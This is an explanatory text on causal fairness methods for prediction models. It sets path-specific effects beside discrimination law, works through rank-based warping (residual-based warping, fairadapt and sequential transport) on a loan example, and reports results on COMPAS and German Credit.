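Accepting a path leaves open how strong the influence along it may be. Earlier methods required the effects along unacceptable paths to be zero and set no limit on the others. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) proposed that the attribute's effect on the prediction along an accepted path should equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path. For example, if career differences lower women's rate of repayment by five percentage points, they may lower the bank's predictions for women by five points,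 but not by ten.

They show that two well-known fairness criteria lie at opposite ends of this scheme. Accepting no path gives statistical parity, under which predictions contain no information about the attribute. Accepting every path gives predictive parity. Among people with the same prediction, the attribute gives no further information about the outcome, because the prediction already reflects all of its influence. The fair world lies between the two, since it accepts only the spurious effect.

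The proponents of the fair world have since moved towards this position. Leininger and colleagues say that *What Is Fairness?* also contains an adjusted definition for cases where people consider certain path-specific effects admissible. They use the stricter definition themselves to keep the presentation simple, but say that extensions are straightforward and depend only on suitable methods for adjusting the data.

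*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) removes all causal effects of the attribute by default and keeps paths only as exceptions for business necessity. The paper notes that data can't always identify path-specific effects. For some exceptions, the method has to assume that people would keep their rank when the causes of a feature change. For example, it assumes that a woman whose income is high among women in her career would, as a man, have an income that is high among men in his career.

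Still, removing every effect by default has a practical advantage, because anyone who wants to keep a path has to justify it. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues imagine such an argument between Amina and the bank. The bank says the gap between her real and fair-world predictions comes from her career path, which it considers a valid reason to expect a higher risk. Amina points to a negative effect of gender that remains after accounting for her degree and whether she has a leadership role. They can have this argument only because the analysis separates the paths, even though the fair world removes them all.

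A causal graph cannot settle who is right about the career path. Using the Adult data, the US census records described earlier, *Causal Humility* (2026) lists education, occupation, class of worker, relationship and marital status as features whose meaning depends on what one assumes about society. If schools offered everyone the same opportunities, differences in education might be fair grounds for a decision. If schools steered girls away from well-paid subjects, decisions based on education pass on that earlier injustice. *Causal Humility* proposes that analysts publish a "Causal Card" with each fairness claim, listing the contested features, the graphs they considered and their assumptions.

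### Business necessity in law

Accepting some paths resembles US disparate-impact law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, a disparate-impact case has three stages. The plaintiff first shows that a policy has an adverse impact on a protected group. The employer may then defend the policy as "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by offering an alternative that serves the employer's interests with less disparity.

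*PopResume* interprets the employer's defence causally, as a claim that the disparity arises along permissible paths. This fits the second stage well, but it is unclear which paths are permissible. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a long debate over the scope of the defence. On a broad reading, any policy that raises profits is a necessity because it helps the firm avoid bankruptcy, and nearly every path that improves a prediction would then be permissible.

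The third stage fits less well because a list of accepted paths only marks each feature as allowed or not, while a court also asks whether the employer could have managed with less disparity. An employer may have good reason to consider education and still lose because another test of skill works equally well and excludes fewer women. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) explains that many equally accurate prediction models usually exist for the same task, and that some produce smaller disparities than others. A company can therefore hardly claim that it needed the particular model it chose, and the paper discusses a proposal that companies should search for less discriminatory models themselves.

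EU law on indirect discrimination similarly allows a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage if the rule is objectively justified, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *FairPFN* concludes from this that causal methods may preserve a justifiable indirect effect only as far as necessary. This limit is stricter than the one Plečko and Bareinboim propose, since an effect can match the real world exactly and still be larger than the decision-maker needs.

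These rules weaken the legal argument for removing every effect. Courts in both legal systems consider how a disadvantage arises and accept some justifications for it, so the path matters in law. The full fair world is easier to defend as a moral ideal or as a starting point than as a summary of what the law requires.

The US rules have also become less certain in practice. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provision in Title VII, because Congress enacted it, and employees can still sue under it. But a disparity that would once have prompted a federal investigation may no longer do so.

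### Direct effects and direct discrimination

Causal analysis and the law both use the words "direct" and "indirect", but not with exactly the same meanings. Plečko and Bareinboim link direct effects to disparate treatment, which is useful, but the two correspond only loosely.

The direct effect depends on which features the analyst recorded, as in the census analysis that left out occupation. A court would not change its view of what an employer did just because the analyst recorded another feature.

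Whether an effect is direct or indirect also depends on whose decision the graph describes. In the loan example, women earn three units less than men of the same age in the same career. If an employer pays them less because they are women, the employer is discriminating directly. In the lender's graph, that act is part of an indirect effect, because it affects the score through income. If the outcome is repayment rather than the lender's score, a direct effect of gender need not come from anyone treating women and men differently.

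Courts sometimes also classify an effect that runs through a mediator as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on grounds of sex. A causal graph would normally place pregnancy between sex and the hiring decision. Intent can have a similar result in US law. An employer who requires a certain degree in order to keep women out is liable for disparate treatment, even though gender affects the decision only through the degree.

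Discrimination law uses causal reasoning. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) states a common version of the idea, that a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she is treated worse than others because of her race. The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to sex in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned employees fired for being gay or transgender. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, the man's sex is a cause of his firing.

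The comparison shows discrimination only because the Court changed the man's sex and kept the sex of the people he was attracted to. Had it compared him with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have dismissed, it would have shown no effect of sex. A causal test of discrimination must therefore specify what to hold fixed, just as a direct effect must.

### Can gender or race be a cause?

A more basic objection is that gender and race are not the kind of causes these methods assume. Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that counterfactual tests of discrimination treat race as a physical trait that one could change without changing the rest of a person's life. The blog post *Beneath Every Application of Causal Inference to ML Lies a Ridiculously Hard Social Science Problem* (2023) applies her criticism to Judea Pearl, who described the central question in an employment case as whether the employer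 would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal. If race is a social category, everything else could not have been equal, because people's schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by others are part of what it means to belong to a race in a given society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann developed this point for sex in 2020. Intervening on a variable requires it to be separate from its effects, but they argue that many features researchers draw as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. For instance, the norms that steer women towards certain careers help define what being a woman means in a society. An arrow from gender to career would then misdescribe the relation, much as an arrow from being a bachelor to being unmarried would.

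Selecting particular paths does not avoid the problem. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), path-specific methods still switch race between black and white at the top of a causal diagram and follow the consequences downwards, adding only a judgement about which consequences are fair.

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker reply that their method intervenes only on the mediators and the outcome, and never changes anyone's gender or race. In the loan example, it replaces a woman's income with that of a man whose income ranks the same among men of her age as hers does among women of her age. This doesn't require knowing what she would have been like as a man. A policy could do something similar, such as a law that raises women's pay to the level of men's.

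The reply rebuts the claim that the method depends on an impossible intervention, because moving a woman's income to the same rank in the men's distribution is well defined regardless of what gender is.

It does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the method still needs the graph to determine which features to change. In the example, men differ from women in both income and age, and the method adjusts income but not age. The only reason is that gender causes the difference in income but not the difference in age. If "gender causes income" makes no sense, the analyst has no reason to adjust one and not the other. The men's distribution is also an uncertain standard, because what men do and earn depends in turn on the norms that the fair world is supposed to remove.

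The results also depend little on whether a method intervenes on the protected attribute. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker compared their method, which does not, with fairadapt, a program by Plečko and Meinshausen that sets the attribute to a baseline value. In the simulated credit data, the average difference in predicted risk between men and women was 0.112 before correction, −0.002 with their method and 0.001 with fairadapt. The methods differed in how well they identified the women whom discrimination had harmed most, but they also used different statistical models, so this difference is not evidence that avoiding an intervention on gender improves the estimates.

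A defender of the fair world could replace the strong claim about causes with a weaker one, that the arrows from gender stand for particular practices, such as unequal pay or discouraging girls from technical subjects, which people could in principle change one at a time. This makes better sense of the word "cause", but it requires evidence about each practice, which a column recording only whether someone is a man or a woman does not provide.

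## How features are warped

In the loan example, the equations gave the woman with a career of 1 and an income of 5 a fair-world career of 3 and income of 12. A real lender doesn't know the equations, but it can use its records to compare her with other women in a similar position. Warping methods use a person's rank among similar members of her own group in place of the noise. They then give her the value at the same rank among similar members of the reference group.

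With men as the reference group, the warped value x̃ of a woman's feature x solves this equation:

P(X ≤ x̃ | A = 1, z̃) = P(X ≤ x | A = 0, z)

Here z stands for the feature's direct causes other than gender, which for income are age and career. The right-hand side is her rank, the share of comparable women whose value is no higher than hers. On the left, z̃ contains the same causes after warping, so her age is unchanged but her career has already been warped.

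The rank can replace the noise if, among people of the same gender, age and career, a higher noise term always means a higher income. Ranking these people by income then gives the same order as ranking them by noise. The equations can otherwise have any form. The method also assumes that a woman would keep her rank in the fair world. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, call this the quantile preservation assumption and concede that no data could test it.

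Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker call the resulting distributions "rank-preserving interventional distributions" and describe the approach as quasi-individual. Nobody can observe the same woman in both worlds, so her exact fair-world income cannot be known, and her rank among similar women is the nearest available substitute.

### Warping one woman's record

Suppose the noise terms in the loan example follow bell curves around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for career and 3 for income. Career depends only on gender, so a woman's career is compared with those of all women, and a career of 1 exceeds 84 percent of them. Men's careers average 2, so a man needs a career of 3 to exceed 84 percent of men's.

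We compare her income with that of women of her age and career. They earn 2 on average, and her income of 5 again exceeds 84 percent of theirs. The matching men have her age and her warped career of 3. They earn 9 on average, and the income at her rank among them is 12. Matching her to men with her recorded career of 1 would be wrong, because it would give her an income of only 8 and leave out the four units she lost through gender's effect on her career.

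The score comes last because it depends on both features:

| Variable | Recorded value | Comparable women | Her rank | Comparable men | Warped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 1 | all | 84% | all | 3 |
| Income | 5 | career 1, age 0 | 84% | career 3, age 0 | 12 |
| Score | 6 | career 1, income 5, age 0 | 50% | career 3, income 12, age 0 | 19 |

The ranks give the same values as the equations without requiring the coefficients, provided there are enough records of similar women and men.

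### What happens to the spurious part

Warping raises every woman's score by 13 points and leaves the men's scores unchanged. This reduces the gap from 16 points to 3, the same gap as in the fair world. The remaining 3 points are the spurious part of the original gap.

This part of the gap remains because the method doesn't change the women's ages and compares each woman with men of her own age. If the analyst ignored age, each woman would be compared with all men, who are older on average. Assuming ages are equally spread out in both groups, the example woman would then get an income of 13 instead of 12, as if she were one unit older. The women's average score would rise to 16, and the gap would disappear. The gap would also disappear if the analyst drew an arrow from gender to age and warped age as well.

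In this example, the correct gap after warping is three. A method that reduced the gap to zero would have removed a difference that gender did not cause, so a gap of zero does not by itself show that warping worked.

### Residual-based warping

Finding a rank among similar women takes a lot of data. The lender would need to know the whole distribution of incomes for women of each age and career, and then the same for men. Even a large data set may contain only a handful of women with a given combination. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker therefore estimate only the average for each combination, and take the ranks from the residuals, the differences between people's actual values and those averages. For income, the five steps are:

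1. Fit one model to the women's records and another to the men's. Each predicts income from age and career. Call the predictions m_f(z) for women and m_m(z) for men. Any type of model will do.
2. Calculate everyone's residual, which is r = x − m_f(z) for a woman and r = x − m_m(z) for a man.
3. Find each woman's rank among the women's residuals: p = (number of women with a residual ≤ r) / (number of women).
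4. Find the male residual at that rank. This is the smallest male residual q for which at least a share p of the men's residuals are ≤ q.
5. Add it to the men's prediction at her warped causes: x̃ = m_m(z̃) + q.

With accurate models, the example woman's predicted income is 2, so her residual is 3 and her rank is 84 percent. The male residual at that rank is also 3, and adding it to the men's prediction of 9 gives her a warped income of 12. The third and fourth steps seem unnecessary here because men's incomes vary around their average as much as women's do. If men's incomes varied twice as much, the male residual at her rank would be 6 and her warped income would be 15.

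In the graph that Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker use, no mediator influences another, so only the outcome needs warped inputs in the last step. In the loan example, career influences income, so income needs warped inputs too.

The sign of the residuals is worth checking when programming the method. In the earlier workshop version of the paper, Bothmann and colleagues subtract the actual value from the prediction but still add the result in the fifth step. This would turn high earners into low earners. The example woman's residual would be −3 and her warped income 6. The later version correctly subtracts the prediction from the actual value.

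The drawback of the shortcut is that it ranks a woman's residual against those of all women, including women of other ages and careers. If incomes vary more among older people, an older woman who earns moderately well for her age can have a larger residual than the best-paid young woman, and the method will rank her higher. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker mention a more flexible technique that estimates the full distributions from the data but requires more computation.

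### Yes-or-no features, outcomes and new applicants

Many features have only two values, such as whether an applicant has small savings (1) or not (0). For these, the models in the first step predict a probability. Suppose the women's model predicts a 0.6 probability that a 22-year-old has small savings, and she does have them. Her residual is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If this is higher than 70 percent of women's residuals, and the men's residual at the same rank is −0.2, the method adds −0.2 to the probability that the men's model predicts for her age. If that probability is 0.3, her warped value is 0.1.

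Her value for small savings is now a fraction rather than 0 or 1. Adding a residual between −1 and 1 to a probability between 0 and 1 can give anything from −1 to 2, so the result isn't always a valid probability. The analyst can round it to 0 or 1 by setting a threshold. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker recommend using the unrounded value for any further warping, because it preserves more information about the person's rank.

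The lender also has to warp the outcomes of past applicants, since it will train its model on them. In an example from Plečko and Meinshausen, a model trained on corrected features and uncorrected outcomes gave weight to a feature only because it was associated with the protected attribute, even though it had no influence on the outcome. The same could happen with age in the loan example. After warping, women have the same careers and incomes as men of their age, but their recorded scores are still 13 points lower. Age is the only remaining feature that distinguishes the groups, so the model would give it too much weight and lower the predicted scores of young applicants of both genders because of an effect of gender.

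Once the features and outcomes are warped, the lender trains an ordinary prediction model on them, leaving out gender. The model needs no additional fairness constraint if the warping has worked.

When a woman applies, the lender calculates her residual from the women's model, ranks it among the residuals of the women in the training data, and adds the male residual at that rank to the prediction from the men's model. It does this for each feature in causal order but not for the outcome, which it wants to predict. A man's record goes into the model unchanged. The lender therefore has to know each applicant's gender, which is the opposite of fairness through unawareness and may be hard to reconcile with the US ban on disparate treatment.

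### fairadapt

Plečko and Meinshausen's program fairadapt is older than residual-based warping and follows the same plan. Their example is also a loan, with education in place of career. Fairadapt first gives each woman the education at her rank among men, then the salary at her rank among men with that education. It calculates the outcome in the same way. Unlike residual-based warping, it also sets everyone's gender to the reference value. This makes no difference to the data because, as Leininger and colleagues point out, the analyst can restore people's real gender afterwards.

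The practical difference is that the program finds the ranks with quantile regression forests. An ordinary random forest has many decision trees that each sort the training records into small groups. To predict a woman's salary, the forest averages the salaries of the records that fall into the same groups as hers. A quantile regression forest keeps all of those salaries instead of just their average, so it can estimate what share of them are below hers. Salaries can therefore vary more among older people than among younger ones without distorting the ranks, but the forest needs more data to estimate a whole distribution well.

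For features with only a few possible values, fairadapt draws the new value at random. In the stylised Berkeley model, a woman who applied to the arts and humanities would have had a 40 percent chance of choosing science if she had been a man, so the program moves each such woman to science with a probability of 40 percent. Two women with identical records can end up in different departments, and running the program again can swap their departments.

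If a feature has several ordered values, such as levels of education, Plečko and Meinshausen choose the moves that change people's levels as little as possible. If the categories have no natural order, they suggest ranking them by how often members of the reference group in each category have a good outcome. If no ranking makes sense, every change of category counts as equally large.

The original version required that nothing in the graph influence the protected attribute. *fairadapt* (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024) dropped this requirement and also let the user replace the forests with linear models or neural networks. Its worked example takes women as the reference group. A male university applicant whose school grades are better than those of 70 percent of men is given grades better than those of 70 percent of women. His test score and then his admission score are calculated in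 the same way.

Plečko and Meinshausen also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quantile preservation assumption. If the graph is right and the estimates are accurate, a model that uses only fully adapted features gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, even if individuals would not have kept their ranks. In that case, the predictions are too high for some women and too low for others, but the errors don't favour either group. The guarantee applies to the original setting, in which nothing influences the attribute and there is no spurious part.

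### Optimal transport, one mediator at a time

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, also gives a reason to match ranks. Suppose two women earn 1 and 5 and two men earn 4 and 12. Matching by rank moves the first woman up by 3 and the second up by 7, a total of 10. The other pairing moves the first woman up by 11 and the second down by 1, a total of 12. For a single numerical feature, no pairing has a smaller total than matching by rank. Plečko and Meinshausen argue that this supports their assumption, because matching by rank changes people's records as little as possible.

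With several features, one could move them all at once by pairing women with men so that the total change in the features is as small as possible. Researchers have built counterfactuals this way without a causal graph, but the method ignores the arrow from career to income. A woman who earned exceptionally well for her career might be paired with a man who earns only an average income for his career, because his record was the closest match. The result can also depend on the units of measurement, because the total adds changes in career to changes in income.

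Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, solve this by moving one mediator at a time in the order of the graph. For each numerical mediator, they calculate

x̃ = Q₁(F₀(x | z) | z̃)

F₀ gives the person's rank among members of her own group with the same causes z, and Q₁ gives the value at that rank in the other group, among people with the warped causes z̃. This is the same equation as at the start, solved for x̃. For the woman in the example, it again gives a career of 3 and then an income of 12. If two mediators don't influence each other, they can be warped in either order.

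For numerical features, sequential transport has the same target as fairadapt but estimates it differently. Fernandes Machado and colleagues replace fairadapt's forests with kernel methods, which give more weight to records closer to the person in question. These methods become less reliable when a feature has many causes, because few records are then close to the person on all of them.

For a categorical feature, a model first estimates how likely a person is to fall into each category, given the feature's causes. The method maps these probabilities to the other group's distribution, then converts the result into a single category. The simplest way is to choose the most likely category, but this can distort the share of people in each one. If every woman had a probability of 0.6 for one category and 0.4 for another, all of them would end up in the first. Fernandes Machado and colleagues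 therefore offer an alternative that assigns the categories jointly, so that their shares match the target group's.

Unlike fairadapt, this method involves no random draw, so the same data always give the same result. However, it uses less of a person's own record. The probabilities come from the causes of the feature, so two people with the same values for those causes start from the same list even if they are in different categories. Residual-based warping would distinguish them, because their residuals differ.

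Sequential transport also splits each person's change into two parts, using separate models of the outcome for the two groups. The indirect part is the change in a woman's score when the women's model is applied to her warped features instead of her recorded ones. The direct part is the further change when the men's model is applied to the same warped features. For the woman in the loan example, the indirect part is 9 points and the direct part is 4. These figures are reliable only if the data include women with careers and incomes like her warped ones, because otherwise the women's model must extrapolate.

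### Results for COMPAS

Fernandes Machado and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County. The outcome was whether a defendant reoffended within two years, rather than the software's prediction. They moved the non-white defendants' records to the distributions of white defendants, and compared sequential transport with five other methods:

| Method | Indirect | Direct | Total |
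|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential transport | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| fairadapt | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Optimal transport of all mediators at once | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| The same, with smoothing | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Neural networks that learn the equations | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Linear mediation model | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

Non-white defendants' estimated rate of reoffending would fall by eight percentage points under sequential transport, and six of those points come from the mediators. The paper describes this as about two thirds of the disparity, although the rounded figures give three quarters. The number of prior offences and the degree of the charge contribute most, and age contributes a little.

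The methods' estimates of the indirect part range widely, from −0.09 to 0.04, so it isn't clear whether giving non-white defendants the white defendants' records would lower or raise their estimated rate. The disagreement between fairadapt and sequential transport is especially surprising because both match ranks along the graph. Some of it may come from how they treat categories, or from the forests and kernels, but there is no known correct answer for the real data to check them against. In the same paper's simulations, with 600 people in each of 200 runs, the transport methods gave broadly similar averages, so agreement on simulated data does not ensure agreement on real data.

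In the graph, race also influences age, so the method warps age and counts its contribution as indirect, whereas Plecko and Bareinboim counted it as spurious. Fernandes Machado and colleagues say that placing race at the top of the graph is a convention. They say the figures describe how the difference between the groups is distributed along the assumed paths, and they do not claim that age's contribution is causal.

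### A test with a known fair world

In a simulation, researchers can check whether a method finds the right answer because they generate the fair world themselves. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker ran this check with the simulated credit applicants described earlier. In each of 1,000 runs, they trained the models on 10,000 applicants and tested them on 1,000 others. Age was independent of gender, so there was no spurious part and the gap in predicted risk should have fallen to zero.

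Before correction, the average gap was 0.112. The researchers also tested in each run whether the corrected values had the same distribution as those in the fair world:

| Result | Residual-based warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in predicted risk | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Range of the gap in the middle 95% of runs | −0.015 to 0.012 | −0.027 to 0.029 |
| Runs rejecting equality, credit amount | 0% | 8.8% |
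| Runs rejecting equality, savings | 0.4% | 27.6% |
| Runs rejecting equality, risk | 0% | 17.9% |
| Correlation with the true ranking of individual changes | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Fairadapt's results vary about twice as much from run to run as those of residual-based warping, and they match the fair-world distributions less often. The last row compares two rankings of individuals, one by how much their prediction changed between the real world and the corrected one, and the other by the true change. Residual-based warping was somewhat better at finding the people most affected by discrimination.

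The setup of the comparison favours residual-based warping, however. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker drew the credit amounts from gamma distributions, a family of skewed curves for positive numbers, and generated savings and risk with logistic equations. They then used gamma and logistic regressions as their warping models, which already had the right form and only had to estimate the coefficients. The forests in fairadapt had to learn the form from the data and ran with default settings. A real lender wouldn't know the right form in advance, and the researchers call for tests with other models and graphs.

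The rejection rates near zero are also weaker evidence than they seem. At the researchers' 5 percent threshold, even two independent samples from the same distribution would fail such a test in about 5 percent of runs. The samples here were not independent, because the researchers generated both worlds from the same random seed, so both contained the same people with the same ages and genders. This makes the test easier to pass for both methods, so the comparison between them is more informative than the low rates.

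Leininger and colleagues found hardly any difference between the methods in their own simulation, which had 25 runs and groups of equal size. The gap between the groups' predictions was 17.5 percentage points in the simulated real-world data and 1.8 points after either correction. Data from the true fair world gave a gap of 1.3 points, so most of the remaining gap was probably due to chance. Both methods also gave similarly small gaps on real mortgage data. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues also use both methods, but leave a thorough comparison with other kinds of warping to later research.

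In all of these simulations, the methods used the correct graph. Both methods did worse when Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker let gender influence age but omitted this effect from the graph.

### German Credit

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker also applied both methods to the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 real credit applicants labelled as good or bad risks. They assumed the same graph as in the simulation for illustration, not because evidence supported it. Warping raised every woman's predicted probability of being a good risk, while the men's predictions did not change significantly on average.

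One of the women with the largest change was 22 years old, had small savings and wanted to borrow 1,567. Warping raised the amount to 2,095 and moved her out of the small-savings category. Her predicted probability of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Across the whole data set, warping changed savings far more than the amount of credit, and fairadapt gave the same result.

The women who appeared most disadvantaged differed between the two methods. The four largest changes under residual-based warping belonged to women aged 20 to 22, while the four largest under fairadapt belonged to women aged 24 to 37. All eight women had small savings before warping and none did afterwards. Who appears to have suffered most may therefore depend largely on this one yes-or-no feature, which one method rounds at a threshold and the other draws at random. A woman who wanted to cite the size of her change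 in a complaint would have reason to ask how much it depends on the method.

Some men's predictions also changed, even though warping did not change their records. Young men tended to gain a little, and two men aged 57 and 66 each lost four percentage points. These predictions changed because the lender's model learns from women's warped records as well as men's records, and so gives the same features different weights.

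## Partially warped features

Full warping raises the example woman's income from 5 to 12. Three of those seven units make up for lower pay within a career, and the other four make up for being in a lower-paid career. To correct only one of these effects, or to find out how much each has lowered her income, an analyst needs an income with only one effect removed. This income is the partially warped feature from the appendix to *Privilege Scores*, by Bothmann and colleagues.

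### Four versions of one income

To explain a person's disadvantage, Bothmann and colleagues remove the arrows from gender to her features one at a time and record how the lender's prediction changes. At each stage they need her features as they would be without the arrows removed so far. The paper's main text follows a simple rule, using the warped value of every feature that descends from a removed arrow and the recorded value of every other feature.

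The simple rule works if each feature descends from only one of these arrows. In the loan example, income descends from two. The pay arrow runs from gender to income, and the career arrow runs from gender to career, which in turn affects income. Under the simple rule, removing either arrow would change her income to 12. Removing the pay arrow would therefore also correct for her career, and removing it after the career arrow would change nothing, as if unequal pay had not lowered her income.

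The appendix therefore distinguishes several warped incomes. The equations of the loan example give their values:

| Notation | Arrow removed | 3 × gender + 2 × career + age + noise | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | none | 3·0 + 2·1 + 0 + 3 | 5 |
| x̃2(x2) | pay | 3·1 + 2·1 + 0 + 3 | 8 |
| x̃2(x1) | career | 3·0 + 2·3 + 0 + 3 | 9 |
| x̃2(x1, x2), or just x̃2 | both | 3·1 + 2·3 + 0 + 3 | 12 |

The symbols in brackets label the routes that the analyst has removed and are not inputs of a function. So x̃2(x1) is her income without gender's influence through career, and x̃2(x2) is her income without gender's direct influence.

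She would earn 8 if employers paid her as they would pay a man with her actual career. She would earn 9 if gender had not affected her career but employers still underpaid women. Both salaries are partially warped. In the fair world, she would earn 12.

Career has only one arrow from gender, so its value is either 1 or 3. Pairing each of the four incomes with its career value gives four (career, income) profiles: (1, 5), (1, 8), (3, 9) and (3, 12). If the lender still treats her as a woman, these profiles score 6, 9, 12 and 15. Removing the pay arrow adds three points whether or not the career arrow is still there, because the effects in this example are additive. If the lender's model multiplied features, the gain would depend on which arrow was removed first, so Bothmann and colleagues average over the possible orders.

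### Finding the versions without the equations

Bothmann and colleagues define these versions but don't give a procedure for calculating them from a lender's records. A two-step procedure follows from the definition of warping.

As in full warping, the first step places the woman's income at the 84th percentile among women of her age and actual career.

The second step is to find the income at that rank in another distribution. Full warping always uses men with her warped career. Partial warping leaves two choices open, one for each arrow:

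| Income at the 84 percent rank among | Actual career (1) | Warped career (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 9 |
| Men | 8 | 12 |

Moving from the women's row to the men's row removes the pay arrow. Moving from her actual career to her warped one removes the career arrow. In symbols, with F₀ for the rank among women and Q for the value at a given rank:

x̃2 = Q_g(F₀(x2 | x1, c) | x1′, c)

Here g is 0 for the women's distribution or 1 for the men's, and x1′ is either her actual or her warped career. Matching her to men with her recorded career gave 8, which is the right income if only the unequal pay is to be corrected, but not her fully warped income.

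With more features, the analyst goes through them in causal order, as in full warping. But she looks up a feature's new value in the reference group if she has removed the direct arrow into that feature, and in the person's own group otherwise. If she has removed no arrow that leads to the feature, the person keeps the recorded value.

The residual shortcut also works here, and it is even simpler when we remove only the career arrow. The model of women's incomes predicts 2 for the woman's actual career and 6 for her warped one. Her residual of 3 needs no conversion because the same model still applies to her, so her income becomes 6 + 3 = 9.

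The two partial versions rely on different halves of the quantile preservation assumption. Version 8 assumes that a woman would keep her rank if employers paid her like a man in the same career. Version 9 assumes that she would keep her rank among women if she moved to a different career. The second assumption seems harder to defend, because a woman who earns well for a nurse might not earn well for an engineer. Full warping needs both assumptions, but partial warping at least lets critics say which one they reject.

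### Each version as a counterfactual

Write X1(a) for the career a person would have had with gender a, and X2(a, x1) for the income they would have had with gender a and career x1. The four incomes are then:

| Income | Counterfactual |
|---|---|
| 5 | X2(0, X1(0)) |
| 8 | X2(1, X1(0)) |
| 9 | X2(0, X1(1)) |
| 12 | X2(1, X1(1)) |

The first and last incomes use the same gender throughout. The two partially warped incomes are nested counterfactuals like those that define direct and indirect effects, with income in place of the lender's score.

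Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world" and explain why no experiment on the attribute and the mediator can produce them. An experimenter who sets someone's gender to "woman" to learn which career they would have can no longer set it to "man" to observe the pay. This is a problem for averages as well as for individuals.

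Suppose, for example, that careers are either well paid or badly paid and incomes are either high or low. Half of women are in well-paid careers. Among men, 80 percent of those in well-paid careers have a high income, as do 40 percent of those in badly paid careers. We want to know what share of women would have a high income if employers paid them like men in their actual careers. If the career someone would choose as a woman is unrelated to what they would earn as a man in a given career, the share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60 percent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent, according to the bounds that Robins and colleagues give for yes-or-no variables.

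They illustrate how the assumption can fail with two imaginary studies of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness. Patients in the first study randomly receive the drug or a placebo, and a clinic treats them if a side effect damages their eyes. Patients in the second study decide whether to buy the drug and have no clinic. Some people are more willing than others to accept medical treatment. In the first study, this willingness affects who uses the clinic but not who gets the drug. In the second, it affects only who takes the drug. Comparing people with and without the drug is therefore sound within either study. But neither study shows how patients would fare if they had a clinic and chose whether to take the drug, because the people who would buy it are also the ones who would go to the clinic.

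The same could happen with careers. Perhaps ambition determines which careers women enter, while among men it affects only their pay within a career. Comparisons within each gender would then be sound, but the women in well-paid careers would gain the most from men's pay rules. The rank method would not account for this and could get the distribution of partially warped incomes wrong. Full warping doesn't have this problem at the group level, because the fully warped incomes of women should have the same distribution as the incomes of men of the same age.

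Robins and colleagues propose to avoid cross-world quantities by splitting the attribute into components. One component of gender might be what families and schools respond to when they steer children towards careers, and another what employers respond to when they set pay. The 8 is then her income with the first component set to "woman" and the second to "man". This describes a single world, and an experiment in which employers set pay without knowing a worker's gender could approximate it. Where the data determine the effects, the formulas are the same as for nested counterfactuals.

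Partial warping suits this reading well if, as a defender of the fair world might say, the arrows stand for separate practices. But the components must then be separable, which is doubtful for careers that pay badly because mostly women work in them.

### The number of versions and the data they need

A feature that descends from m arrows can have 2^m versions, because the analyst can remove or keep each arrow. Ten arrows would give 1,024 versions. In the example, the lender's score descends from the career arrow, the pay arrow and the arrow for the lender's own preference, so the woman's score has eight versions: 6, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16 and 19.

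Bothmann and colleagues don't expect this to be a problem in practice, since people usually want to examine only a few paths. In a model that only adds effects, you can calculate the amount for each arrow once and add the amounts together. Finding enough similar people is harder.

Full warping looks up the woman's income among men with a career of 3, which is only one standard deviation above the men's average. Estimating the 9 requires data on women with a career of 3, which is three standard deviations above the women's average. Only about one woman in 740 has a career that good, so a data set with 10,000 women would contain about 13 of them. To find the 84th percentile of income, the analyst would have to rely on those few women or extend the women's model beyond its data. The 8 is much easier to estimate, because plenty of men have a career of about 1.

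In the worst case, an occupation has always excluded women, so there is no record of how badly it would have paid them. The version with the career arrow removed and the pay arrow intact then has no basis in the data.

The lender's prediction model also has to handle these mixed profiles. If it ignores gender, (3, 9) poses no problem, because 9 is exactly what the average man of her age earns in a career of 3. If it uses gender, it must make a prediction for a kind of woman who hardly appears in its training data. Fernandes Machado and colleagues recommend checks for this in their own method, such as measuring how far each corrected profile lies from the nearest real member of the group. They also suggest leaving out people for whom the overlap is very poor. An analyst could use the same checks for partial warping.

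### What removing arrows cannot do

Removing an arrow removes every path that begins with it. The two-point path directly from career to the score and the four-point path through income both begin with the career arrow, so partial warping removes both or neither.

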